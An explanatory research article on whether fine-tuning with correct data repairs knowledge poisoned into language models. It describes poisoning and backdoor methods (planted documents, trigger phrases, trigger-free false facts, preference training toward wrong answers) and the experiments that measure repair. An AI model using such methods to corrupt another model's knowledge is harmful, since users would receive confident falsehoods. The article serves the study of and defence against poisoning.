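# Can fine-tuning on correct data repair poisoned knowledge in a language model?

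## What is poisoned knowledge, and what would count as repairing it?

A large language model produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It learns facts from its training text, and if some of that text is false, it can learn the falsehoods in the same way. Poisoned knowledge means facts about which training has taught a model to give false, incomplete or evasive answers, often facts it once got right.

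Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which store everything the model has learned) can train it further. Correct, harmless text is easy to find, but a list of exactly which facts were poisoned may not exist. People therefore hope that further training on correct data about other things will restore the right answers. Whether this works depends on what poisoning did to the true facts, though the apparent result also depends a good deal on what we count as repair.

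### How a model comes to hold a fact

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and after its predictions an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product, because they improve its predictions. For example, if "The capital of France is" appears many times in the text, the model predicts the next token better when its weights favour "Paris".

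*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in a small model of about 44 million weights, trained on invented biographies. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its score then stalled at the best level possible without knowing anything about specific individuals. During the stall, the model developed the attention circuits that carry information from a person's name to the place in the sentence where the answer has to appear. It learned who was born where only after these circuits had formed. According to earlier research, the facts themselves are stored mostly in the feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table from names to attributes.

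Models learn a fact better the more often they see it, but with diminishing returns. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted made-up facts into the pretraining text of 360-million-parameter models and found that accuracy on those facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Going from ten exposures to a hundred would therefore add about as much accuracy as going from a hundred to a thousand. Models also forget facts while training on other data. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes this forgetting as a power law in the number of training steps, so it is fast at first and then slows.

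After pretraining, a developer can train a model further in two main ways. Continued pretraining repeats the pretraining task on new documents, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026), continued pretraining raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial benchmarks by 9.4% to 14.1%, while extra passes of SFT barely helped. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning, which may mainly teach them to extract what they learned in pretraining. If so, SFT should work fairly well when the correct fact survived poisoning and only needs to be brought out, but poorly when the model has to learn the fact again.

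Many fine-tuning experiments, including several on poisoning, leave most of the model alone and train a low-rank adapter, a method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Take one of the model's weight matrices, *W*. LoRA freezes *W*, trains two thin matrices *A* and *B*, and adds their scaled product:

*W′ = W + γBA*

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), *A* and *B* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. That sounds too small to matter, but Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and fall behind only when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. So an adapter has ample room for a few thousand false facts, and its size is not an obvious excuse when a modest dose of correct data fails to repair them. (Dose here means the amount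 of training of a given kind, whether of false or of correct data.)

While an adapter is kept separate, deleting it undoes its effect exactly, because *W* is unchanged. Once someone merges *BA* into *W* and shares only the sum, the recipient can no longer remove it. Repair is hard only when the adapter has been merged in this way or the poisoning changed the full weights directly.

### False facts with and without a trigger

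Security researchers use "poisoning" broadly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an adversarial attack during the training stage. It separates availability poisoning, which degrades a model overall, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which change its behaviour on a small set of inputs. This definition assumes an attacker, but knowledge can be poisoned without one, because a model trained on an honest mistake ends up in the same state as a model trained on a lie.

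A backdoor works only when the prompt contains a trigger, typically an odd phrase that ordinary users never type. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted 250 documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, though it wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

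Poisoning can also work without a trigger phrase. The attacker leaves the prompt unchanged, and the bad behaviour appears on ordinary questions. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "identity trigger". In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with a thousand statements for each false capital. On direct tests with no special wording, the models then preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

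This difference matters for repair. A backdoored model still behaves correctly when the trigger phrase is absent, so further training only has to break the link between the phrase and the bad output. If a model instead gives every user a false fact, its answers don't show whether it still stores the true one.

False content reaches a model by at least three routes, and the most ordinary is web text. In January 2020 Facebook posts, presumably written without language models in mind, claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over a range of matters, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, spread through 256,000 tokens of text, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires contained the claim that people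 had been arrested for arson. After training on the same amount of neutral text, only one of 36 did.

Poisoned knowledge can also come from fine-tuning sets, which are far smaller than pretraining corpora, so each bad example has more influence. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) fine-tuned an unpoisoned model on 80 confident but false answers about hazardous subjects. On other questions about such subjects, the model then stated 16.1% of the required facts correctly, down from 52.6%.

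That experiment was a side test in a study of the third route, deliberate falsification by the developer as a safeguard. When developers release a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the model's refusals to answer dangerous questions. Russinovich trained models to behave normally as released, but to give fluent, wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone had removed the refusals. In the seven of eight models that met the study's criteria, 51% to 90% of those answers contained a fatal flaw. A change to the weights triggers the falsehoods, rather than a phrase in the prompt, so everyone who uses the altered copy gets them. A successful repair would defeat this developer's safeguard, but it poses the same technical question as cleaning bushfire rumours out of a news assistant, where repair is the goal.

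### Four outcomes, one of them repair

Suppose a model used to give the oven temperature for a loaf of bread as 230°C, and poisoning has changed its answer to 130°C. Someone then fine-tunes it on benign data, meaning correct, harmless examples that do not state the poisoned facts. Afterward, the model may return to 230°C, keep giving 130°C, give another wrong temperature, such as 300°C, or stop giving a specific temperature, either by hedging ("bake in a hot oven until done") or by leaving the temperature out.

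Only the return to 230°C counts as repair, with two qualifications. First, the standard is the model's own performance before it was poisoned, which is rarely perfect. In *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024), the unpoisoned Llama 3 model answered about 66% of 1,051 questions on famous people correctly, so a complete repair would mean getting back to 66%. Second, the gain must exceed the change that identical training produces in an unpoisoned model, so a proper test needs such a model as a matched control.

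Removing a planted error can leave a different one in its place, as an experiment by Rezaei and colleagues shows. They corrupted facts in that model and then applied several "unlearning" methods, which try to erase the influence of particular documents. Unlearning differs from benign fine-tuning, but its results can be sorted the same way. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the false documents less probable. Among questions that the original model got right and the corrupted one got wrong, gradient ascent restored the correct answer in 21% of cases and left the planted answer in place in 12%. In the other 66%, the model gave a different wrong answer. If success meant only that the planted answer was gone, this method would have scored nearly 88%.

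Their questions call for short answers, such as a birthplace, and none of the three bins is specifically for vague answers. Longer answers need such a bin, so Tian and Rizoiu label abstentions separately from true answers, injected falsehoods and other wrong answers.

The two main measures for answers made of many facts are the fatal-flaw rate and the correct-element share. The fatal-flaw rate is the share of answers judged to contain an error that makes the whole answer fail. In Russinovich's version, a second language model checks three to seven critical elements in each answer and scores the weakest. The correct-element share is the share of the facts an answer needs that it states correctly. A lower fatal-flaw rate does not necessarily mean that the answers contain more correct facts.

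A bread recipe shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a usable recipe needs ten elements: the amounts of flour, water, salt and yeast, the water temperature, the kneading time, the lengths of the first and second rise, the oven temperature and the baking time.

| State of the model | Correct | Wrong value | Vague or missing | Correct-element share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
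| Poisoned | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% |

Wrong values have dropped from eight to two, a 75% improvement on a score that counts only errors. But the cook has the same two correct numbers as before, so the correct-element share is still 20%.

The fatal-flaw rate would fall too. Suppose, for simplicity, that each wrong value has a 30% chance of ruining the loaf, independently of the others, and that the judge does not count a missing or vague element as an error. With eight wrong values, the chance that at least one is fatal is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. With two, it is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Over many recipes, the fatal-flaw rate would drop by 43 percentage points even though the model had recovered no facts. A stricter judge, who fails any recipe that leaves out the yeast, would report a smaller drop or none. The result depends on how the judge treats omissions, and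 Russinovich says explicitly that an answer can have no fatal flaw without having every element right. The study reports both measures in its direct test of benign fine-tuning on a poisoned 14-billion-parameter model.

Replacing a wrong answer with a vague one makes a system that people rely on safer. A cook who reads "bake in a hot oven" at least knows to look up the temperature, while one who reads the wrong temperature, "130°C", may not. But the vague answer doesn't restore the lost knowledge.

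### Hidden or overwritten

Whether fine-tuning on benign data could restore the knowledge depends on what poisoning did to the true fact. The fact may be hidden, still present in the weights but no longer expressed in the model's answers, or it may be overwritten, with the weights that encoded it changed so much that nothing usable remains.

Hidden knowledge is common even in models that nobody has poisoned, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the right one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually produce it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. The strongest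 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25% to 33% of them unless they could reason first. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a related form, latent knowledge: facts that a model misses when it always picks the most likely next word but that appear when its answers are sampled at random.

Overwriting also happens, at least in small models. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their biography model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention circuits stayed stable throughout, and a toy network with no attention layers showed the same collapse, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, where the facts are stored. The new biographies were true and about other people, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can corrupt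 stored facts, but not how often false statements about a known fact do so.

Benign fine-tuning should have different effects under the two conditions. If the truth is hidden, poisoning has mainly changed how the model answers, for instance by giving it a tendency to falsify a certain kind of reply. Training on plain, correct answers about other subjects might weaken that tendency. Many facts, including ones the correct data never mention, should then return together after a fairly small amount of training data.

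If poisoning overwrites the truth, the model can't relearn it from benign data, which by definition do not state the poisoned facts. More training on benign data might weaken the false value and leave the model guessing or hedging, but the correct-element share should stay roughly flat. Only correction, meaning training on true statements of the poisoned facts, could raise that share, presumably about as fast as the model learns any new fact.

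If a model recovers a fact without being retaught it, and could not have guessed it or inferred it from other facts, then the fact was hidden rather than overwritten. If the model does not recover the fact, it may have been overwritten, or it may still be stored in the weights but not made accessible by that particular training. Distinguishing these two cases requires other tests, such as giving the model the training passage where the fact first appeared, or measuring whether it relearns the fact faster than one it never knew.

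## What happened when a poisoned model was fine-tuned on correct data?

Russinovich ran the one direct test of this question, on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Earlier training had taught this copy to give false answers to hazardous requests once someone removed its refusals. Fine-tuning it on correct laboratory protocols roughly halved the share of its answers that contained a fatal flaw, but did not change the share of required facts that it stated correctly.

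### The poisoned model and the correct data

The poisoning had two stages. The first was 300 steps of supervised training on false answers, each with exactly one critical element wrong. The second was four rounds of preference training, 550 steps each, which made the model's own false answers more probable and its useful answers less probable. Russinovich then merged the adapters into the weights, so nobody could undo the poisoning by deleting the adapters.

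Each false training example contained only one false element, but the poisoned model stated only about a sixth of the required elements correctly on questions outside its training set. Even on questions it had trained on, its most common false value matched the planted one only 6.5% of the time, about as often as for a model that had never seen the false examples (6.3%). So the model seems to have learned to falsify answers of this kind in general, rather than memorised a list of false facts. If that is right, fine-tuning on correct data had a reasonable chance of working here.

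The correct data came from BioProBench, a public collection of biological laboratory protocols with test questions. Russinovich trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on long-form protocol examples in two runs, one with 2,000 examples over 300 steps and the other with 20,000 examples over 3,000 steps, so the model saw each example about equally often in both. The larger run was slightly longer than the poisoning, which took about 2,500 steps, though steps in the two kinds of training are not equivalent. During the larger run, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text, fell from 1.41 to 0.93, so the model was evidently learning something from the protocols.

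Another version of the test, which used short question-and-answer pairs, failed because after 300 steps the model answered almost everything with a single short line. Between 75% and 100% of its outputs counted as degenerate, far above the study's limit of 25%, and the unpoisoned model had the same problem. Russinovich rejected this version. That was sensible, because a one-line reply has little room for a fatal error, so the fatal-flaw rate would have meant very little.

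For the main measurements, each model answered 24 questions not used in its training, 64 times each, for a total of 1,536 answers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged whether each critical element was correct, wrong or unverifiable, and whether any error was fatal. An error was fatal if the procedure would fail when followed as written and a layperson would not know why.

Checking each answer element by element was essential, because overall marks barely separated false answers from true ones. When Russinovich had the same judge give each answer one overall mark out of ten, false answers averaged 8.36 and true answers 8.30.

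### Fewer fatal flaws, no more correct facts

All the models in this table had their refusals removed before they answered. The unpoisoned model shows how well Qwen3-14B performed without the false training.

| Model | Answers with a fatal flaw | Required elements stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned, no fine-tuning | 20.4% | 51.6% |
| Poisoned, no fine-tuning | 83.4% | 16.3% |
| Poisoned, after 300 steps | 60.3% | 15.6% |
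| Poisoned, after 3,000 steps | 42.4% | 16.0% |

The number of answers with a fatal flaw fell by about half after fine-tuning on the larger dose of correct data, from about 1,280 of 1,536 to about 650. The final rate is still about twice that of the unpoisoned model, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates (34% to 51% and 12% to 30%) do not overlap. The refusal rate stayed at zero throughout, so a return of the refusals cannot explain the fall.

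However, neither dose of correct data raised the correct-element share, which poisoning had lowered by 35 percentage points. The 24 questions had an average of 4.2 required elements each. A typical answer from the unpoisoned model got about two of them right, while one from the poisoned model got fewer than one right, both before and after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore did not repair the model, by the definition of repair used here.

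Both results can hold, as in the bread recipe, because the two measures use different lists of elements. The judge checks the critical elements it finds in the answer to determine the fatal-flaw rate. The correct-element share uses a list fixed in advance for each question, so a missing element lowers the share just as a wrong one does.

Fine-tuning left the share of correct elements at about 16%, so any fall in wrong elements had to be matched by a rise in vague or missing ones. Russinovich concludes that fine-tuning replaced fatally wrong values with omissions and hedges, and that the additional answers without a fatal flaw were vague rather than correct.

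The two rates in the table would also be consistent with the model replacing fatal wrong values with less serious ones. The judge distinguishes fatal errors from recoverable ones, so this change would lower the fatal-flaw rate. It may explain some of the improvement, and breaking down the 84% into wrong, vague and missing elements at each dose would show how much. Under either explanation, the model recovered no facts.

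The number of fatal errors probably fell by even more than the table suggests, because one answer can contain several. If fatal errors were scattered independently across the answers, the average number per answer would be −ln(1 − *F*), where *F* is the fatal-flaw rate. That is about 1.8 before fine-tuning, 0.9 after the smaller dose and 0.55 after the larger one. These estimates are rough, because the model answers some questions falsely nearly every time, so the errors are not independent. Still, they suggest that the model could have made about two-thirds fewer fatal errors without stating any more of the truth.

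### Harmless laboratory questions

Russinovich also checked whether the fine-tuning improved the poisoned model's harmless knowledge, using questions from a part of BioProBench that the fine-tuning had not used. These questions are normally multiple-choice, but the model had to answer without seeing the options. A fixed program scored the answers to the 451 numerical questions, so these results do not depend on a language model's judgement.

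With its refusals removed, the poisoned model answered 41.0% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning (about 185 questions), 34.6% after 300 steps (about 156) and 35.9% after 3,000 steps (about 162). Both drops from the starting level are statistically significant. The rejected short-answer version ended 11.7 percentage points below the starting level.

After training on up to 20,000 correct protocols, the model was worse at answering questions about protocols. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) notes that BioProBench does not disclose exactly where its questions and answers come from. Some training and test items may therefore draw on related material, even though the items themselves are separate. Any such overlap should have raised the scores after fine-tuning, which makes the decline more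 surprising.

The study's more detailed figures suggest that, on balance, wrong numbers replaced correct answers, which differs slightly from Russinovich's description of hedged answers becoming confidently wrong ones. The scoring program classes every reply as correct, specific but wrong, or no answer. In the poisoned model, the share of replies with no answer stayed roughly stable while the correct share fell by five or six points, so the share of specific wrong answers must have risen by about as much. Some individual hedges may well have turned into wrong numbers.

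This is close to the reverse of what happened on the hazardous questions, where specific errors seem to have given way to vagueness. It counts against the idea that training on correct protocols simply made the model more cautious. The format of the questions may partly explain the difference, since a long procedure can lose a step or a quantity and still read like a complete answer, while a question that asks for one number leaves the model little to omit. The test was not designed to isolate this effect.

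### Can the judge be trusted?

The fatal-flaw rates and correct-element shares both come from GPT-4.1's grading, which is not perfectly consistent. When Russinovich repeated identical calls, 10.6% of the borderline labels on individual elements changed. Averaging over 1,536 answers reduces much of this noise. To check for drift, Russinovich also had GPT-4.1 re-score the unpoisoned model's answers when it scored the fine-tuned ones. The fatal-flaw rate was 20.8%, almost identical to the original 20.4%.

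A bias in one direction would be more serious, so Russinovich had a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, re-judge a sample of 220 answers from across the study. It agreed with 78 of the 85 fatal verdicts it scored. Overall agreement was lower, at 71%, and GPT-5.5 was the stricter judge in 42 of the 49 disagreements. Content filters blocked about 16% of the sample, including a disproportionate share of the worst answers. Two attempts with Anthropic's Claude models failed because Claude declined to score 36% of the answers in one and 58% in the other. Claude confirmed 62 of the 64 fatal verdicts it scored, but the only judges with adequate coverage were OpenAI models.

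Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors. Using another vendor's judge would only partly help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and even across two different kinds of judge. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating a judge against known correct answers, which in this case requires a human expert.

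An expert on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards reviewed 140 answers for Russinovich without knowing which model had produced them or how GPT-4.1 had graded them. GPT-4.1 had graded half of them as fatally flawed. The expert could not decide on 39. Among the rest, the expert confirmed 86% of the fatal verdicts, but also found a fatal flaw in 40% of the answers that GPT-4.1 had passed.

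This kind of leniency also occurs outside hazardous subjects. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on analyzing biological images, the judge model passed 27% of the items an expert had failed and failed only 7% of those the expert had passed.

If the judge is too lenient, the true fatal-flaw rates are higher than the reported ones. That might seem to strengthen the study's case, but it also shrinks the differences between models, because a lenient judge has more errors to miss where it reports few. Russinovich estimates the size of this effect by correcting each reported rate *F* as follows:

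*corrected rate = 0.857F + 0.404(1 − F)*

The corrected fatal-flaw rate counts 85.7% of the fatal verdicts, the share the expert confirmed, plus 40.4% of the passed answers, the share in which the expert found a fatal flaw. This correction shrinks any difference between two models to about 45% of its reported size. On the study's main set of questions, it reduces the increase in Qwen3-14B's fatal-flaw rate from poisoning from 71 percentage points to 32.

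By the same arithmetic, the benefit of the fine-tuning is smaller, with a fall from about 78% to about 60% (19 points) instead of from 83.4% to 42.4% (41 points).

Even that may overstate the improvement, because the correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model. The audit suggests otherwise. GPT-4.1 missed 17 of the 22 fatal flaws that the expert found in answers from unpoisoned models, but only 6 of the 39 in answers from poisoned ones. Perhaps deliberate falsehoods are easier to spot than ordinary mistakes. The audit did not include any of the fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning made the poisoned model's errors look more like ordinary ones, the judge would have missed more of them, and part of the apparent improvement would not be real.

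The finding that no facts came back is more reliable. In a separate blinded check, the study's author reviewed disputed claims from a larger, unpoisoned model. GPT-4.1 had accepted 94% of the claims the author judged true, but also many the author rejected. Because GPT-4.1 erred toward accepting claims, it is unlikely to have missed a large recovery of correct facts.

The scoring could still have missed some recovery, because the required elements come from a single reference answer and a correct procedure that takes another route can be marked wrong. In an audit of elements that the reference model had apparently failed to supply, about 40% were coherent answers by a different route, so the 51.6% for the unpoisoned model is probably too low. Fine-tuning could have produced a real gain that went uncounted if it also moved the poisoned model toward other valid routes. But the two effects would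 have had to cancel almost exactly at both doses to leave the share at 15.6% and then 16.0%. The scoring may have missed a small recovery, but it almost certainly did not miss a return to anything like 51.6%.

### One model and one recipe

Russinovich tested one model on 24 questions with one fine-tuning recipe, and always fine-tuned after removing the refusals. The fatal-flaw rate was still falling at the larger of the two doses, so the test doesn't show where it would have stopped falling. The unpoisoned control also changed under the same training, so the poisoning can't explain all the changes.

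The poisoning was also unusual because it was deliberate, covered a whole class of answers, and included a preference stage that rewarded the model for being wrong. A model that has absorbed a few false claims from the web has been poisoned much less heavily, and its original knowledge may be more intact. The results for Qwen3-14B show that serious errors can fall sharply without any measurable return of correct answers, but they do not establish that every poisoned model would respond the same way.

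## How much of the change is repair, and how much is the ordinary effect of fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can shorten any model's answers, change their format and cause errors on questions the model used to answer correctly. Separating these effects from repair requires at least four models: one poisoned and one clean, each with and without the same fine-tuning.

| | No further training | Further training |
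|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | *P₀* | *P₁* |
| Clean model | *C₀* | *C₁* |

Each symbol stands for that model's error rate, for example its fatal-flaw rate.

Comparing *P₁* with *P₀* shows whether the poisoned model's errors became rarer, but not why. Training that made every model's answers vaguer would lower the fatal-flaw rate without undoing any of the poisoning.

Comparing *P₁* with *C₁*, the matched control, shows how much difference the poisoning still makes. Both models have had the same further training, so any difference between them comes from the poisoning or from chance. If the two rates are equal, the poisoning no longer affects this measure, though both models may still do badly on it.

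Comparing *P₁* with *C₀*, the untouched clean model, shows how far the poisoned model still is from what it would have been without the poisoning. Russinovich treats this as the practical comparison, because a clean model doesn't need repair.

### Splitting the gap

Let *G* be the poisoned model's error rate minus the control's. Before the further training, *G₀ = P₀ − C₀*, and afterward, *G₁ = P₁ − C₁*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

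*G₀ − G₁ = (P₀ − P₁) + (C₁ − C₀)*

The gap between the poisoned model and the control shrinks by the poisoned model's improvement plus the control's deterioration, so someone who looks only at the gap will count the control's deterioration as progress.

In Russinovich's test of fine-tuning on laboratory protocols, the gap in fatal-flaw rates fell from 63.0 percentage points to 16.5 after the smaller dose of correct data and to 8.3 after the larger one. By that measure, 87% of the poisoning's effect was gone after the larger dose. The table splits the fall into two parts. The control's rates after fine-tuning and the last two columns are calculated by subtraction from the rates and gaps Russinovich reports.

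| Fine-tuning | Poisoned model | Gap (points) | Control | Poisoned model's improvement (points) | Control's deterioration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 63.0 | 20.4% | – | – |
| 300 steps | 60.3% | 16.5 | 43.8% | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| 3,000 steps | 42.4% | 8.3 | 34.1% | 41.0 | 13.7 |

After 300 steps of fine-tuning, half of the fall in the gap between the poisoned model and the control (23.4 of 46.5 points) came from the control getting worse. After 3,000 steps, a quarter of the fall (13.7 of 54.7 points) came from the control getting worse. The poisoned model was then still 22 points worse than the untouched clean model. Fine-tuning had therefore removed 65% of the poisoning's effect when measured against the untouched model, compared with 87% when measured against the control.

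The table is also relevant to escalation, which means trying again with more correct data. Between 300 and 3,000 steps, the poisoned model improved by another 17.9 points, while the control, which had no poisoning to undo, improved by 9.7. More than half of the poisoned model's extra improvement therefore also appeared in the control. If even more correct data lowered the poisoned model's fatal-flaw rate further, some of that drop would probably also be an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

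We can't treat the whole fall in the gap as the amount of poisoning undone. Doing so would follow the "difference in differences" method, which economists use to estimate the effects of policies. The method assumes that without any undoing, the poisoned model would have changed by as much as the control did. That is impossible here, because the control got worse by 23.4 points in 300 steps, and adding 23.4 to the poisoned model's starting rate of 83.4% gives 106.8%.

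A less extreme assumption is that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a fatal flaw by the same factor in both models. The control's odds roughly tripled, and the same increase would have taken the poisoned model to about 94%. Its actual rate was 60.3%, so the repair would be about 34 points. The figure would be 23 points if fine-tuning did the poisoned model no ordinary harm, and 47 under the impossible assumption. The four cells limit the range of answers, but choosing one requires an assumption about how the poisoned model would have behaved without any repair.

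Russinovich's experiment with false data shows that the gap between the poisoned model and the control can shrink without any repair. After both models trained on the same 80 false answers about hazardous subjects, the poisoned model's fatal-flaw rate rose from 83.4% to 86.7%, and the control's rose from 20.4% to 84.0%. Because both models were now poisoned, the gap shrank to 2.7 points, smaller than it was after 3,000 steps of training on correct protocols.

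### Fewer correct answers from the clean model

The poisoned model's correct-element share stayed flat, but Russinovich does not report the control's share after the same training, so a recovery could have gone unseen. If the training made even an unpoisoned model forget some correct facts, the poisoned model might have regained a few and lost about as many others.

A voting test gives some evidence on this because it covers both models. For each question, the test takes 64 answers from one model and picks the most common value for each required element. The model passes only if all the picked values are correct. It can pass even when most of its individual answers contain mistakes, if the correct values recur and the wrong ones vary.

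The clean model succeeded on 18 of 24 questions before fine-tuning and on 7 after 300 steps of fine-tuning on correct protocols. After 3,000 steps, the control and the poisoned model succeeded on the same 5 questions.

How successful the fine-tuning looks depends on the comparison. The poisoned model succeeded on 5 questions, up from 2 before fine-tuning, which looks like a small improvement. It exactly matched the identically trained control, which looks like complete success, but it stayed far below the untouched model's 18. Russinovich attributes the match to fine-tuning rather than repair. The rise from 2 to 5 is weak evidence because the 95% confidence interval for the original score already reaches 5, and the scoring grouped the two models' values together only for the later comparison.

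The control's results also suggest that its lower fatal-flaw rate at the larger dose did not come from better knowledge. The rate fell by 9.7 points from the smaller dose to the larger, but the number of questions the control could answer by voting also fell, from 7 to 5.

Correct data may have done this much damage to a clean model because similar facts interfere with each other, which *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) identifies as the cause of much of this kind of forgetting. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about names like "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, even when the model learned many of them. Laboratory protocols are fairly close in subject to the questions in Russinovich's test, so they may have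 disturbed the relevant knowledge more than unrelated text would have. A matched control therefore has to be trained on the same data, as well as for the same number of steps.

### Damage that true statements also cause

The same problem arises when researchers measure the harm from poisoning. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a nine-billion-parameter model, on text that gave Spain's capital as Beijing, and a second copy on matching text that gave it as Madrid. They then tested both on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects.

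The poisoned copy, trained on one false capital, scored 72.97% on general knowledge, 4.39 points below the original model. The truthfully trained copy scored 73.28%, and the confidence interval for the 0.31-point difference between the two copies includes zero. In a second pair, the false text put the spleen on the right side of the body. The poisoned copy fell 8.005 points below the original model but only 0.214 below its truthful control. In both pairs, more than 90% of the decline came from the training rather than the falsehood.

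The poisoning had still worked. The model trained on a false location for the spleen preferred the false answer on all 12 direct tests. MMLU scores barely reflect this kind of change because only six MMLU questions mention the spleen.

A control can also reveal harm that a comparison with the original model misses. When Tian and Rizoiu put five worked examples in each prompt, the copy trained on the false capital scored 72.08%, and the copy given the same amount of training on the truth scored 73.24%. This time, the confidence interval for the 1.16-point difference excludes zero. The original model scored 72.07%, so a comparison with it alone would suggest that training on the falsehood had no effect.

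One control is not enough, however, because scores can vary with the random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with different seeds. In one repeat, the truthful copy fell to 61.07%, and the poisoned copy scored 10.4 points higher. They sensibly do not take this as evidence that false facts improve a model.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that such outliers can be rare but large. It measures how far training on narrow bad examples spreads into broader bad behaviour, and it pairs nearly every bad dataset with a control that has the same prompts but different answers. The average shift in behaviour was −0.023 across 104 controls, compared with 0.233 for the bad datasets. One control, a model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, while no other exceeded 0.090. A researcher who had run only that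 control would have concluded that the bad examples made no difference.

### When the control stops working

Sometimes further training breaks the clean model so badly that we can learn very little from the comparison. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on true statements about capitals, and it then answered all 12 of their main factual questions correctly. But when they asked it to choose between options A and B, it repeated a passage of its training text on all 768 prompts. The copy trained on false capitals gave invalid replies on 648. Without the truthful control, those failures would have looked like damage from the false facts. In their later study of correcting false capitals, they set a minimum standard for the clean models, and six of the nine combinations of model and subject failed it.

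An example from outside language models shows how this affects a repair test. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. The backdoor was meant to make a simulated walker trained with the model fail whenever a small patch appeared in its view. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model and a clean one on clean data at several learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights. The table shows how well a new walker performed after training with each model (higher is better).

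| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned, no patch | Poisoned, patch | Clean, no patch | Clean, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |
| Limited | 0.0001 | 964 | 49 | 957 | 954 |
| Limited | 0.001 | 959 | 120 | 890 | 865 |
| Limited | 0.003 | 52 | 59 | 51 | 43 |

At the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning preserved the walker's normal performance but left the backdoor in place. At the highest, the patch stopped making much difference. With limited data, this happened because neither the poisoned nor the clean model could still walk. All four scores were between 43 and 59, so little gap remained between the two models.

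With full data, the poisoned model's score with the patch rose to 670, so fine-tuning did remove the backdoor's effect. Its score without the patch fell to 648, about a third below its level at the lowest learning rate. The clean model fell much further, to 156 without the patch and 121 with it, so the poisoned model would look better than fully repaired by comparison. Riaño and colleagues conclude that aggressive fine-tuning removes the backdoor only by substantially degrading normal control. Because the same recipe left the two models with such different scores, training at this learning rate is probably unstable, and a single run of each gives little evidence of the size of the damage.

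### What a sound test needs

The four cells show how one course of fine-tuning affects a poisoned and a clean model, but not which feature of the training matters. The fall in the fatal-flaw rate in Russinovich's study could have come from the correct content of the protocols, from their style, or from thousands more weight updates. Telling these apart requires more fine-tuning arms, each applied to both models.

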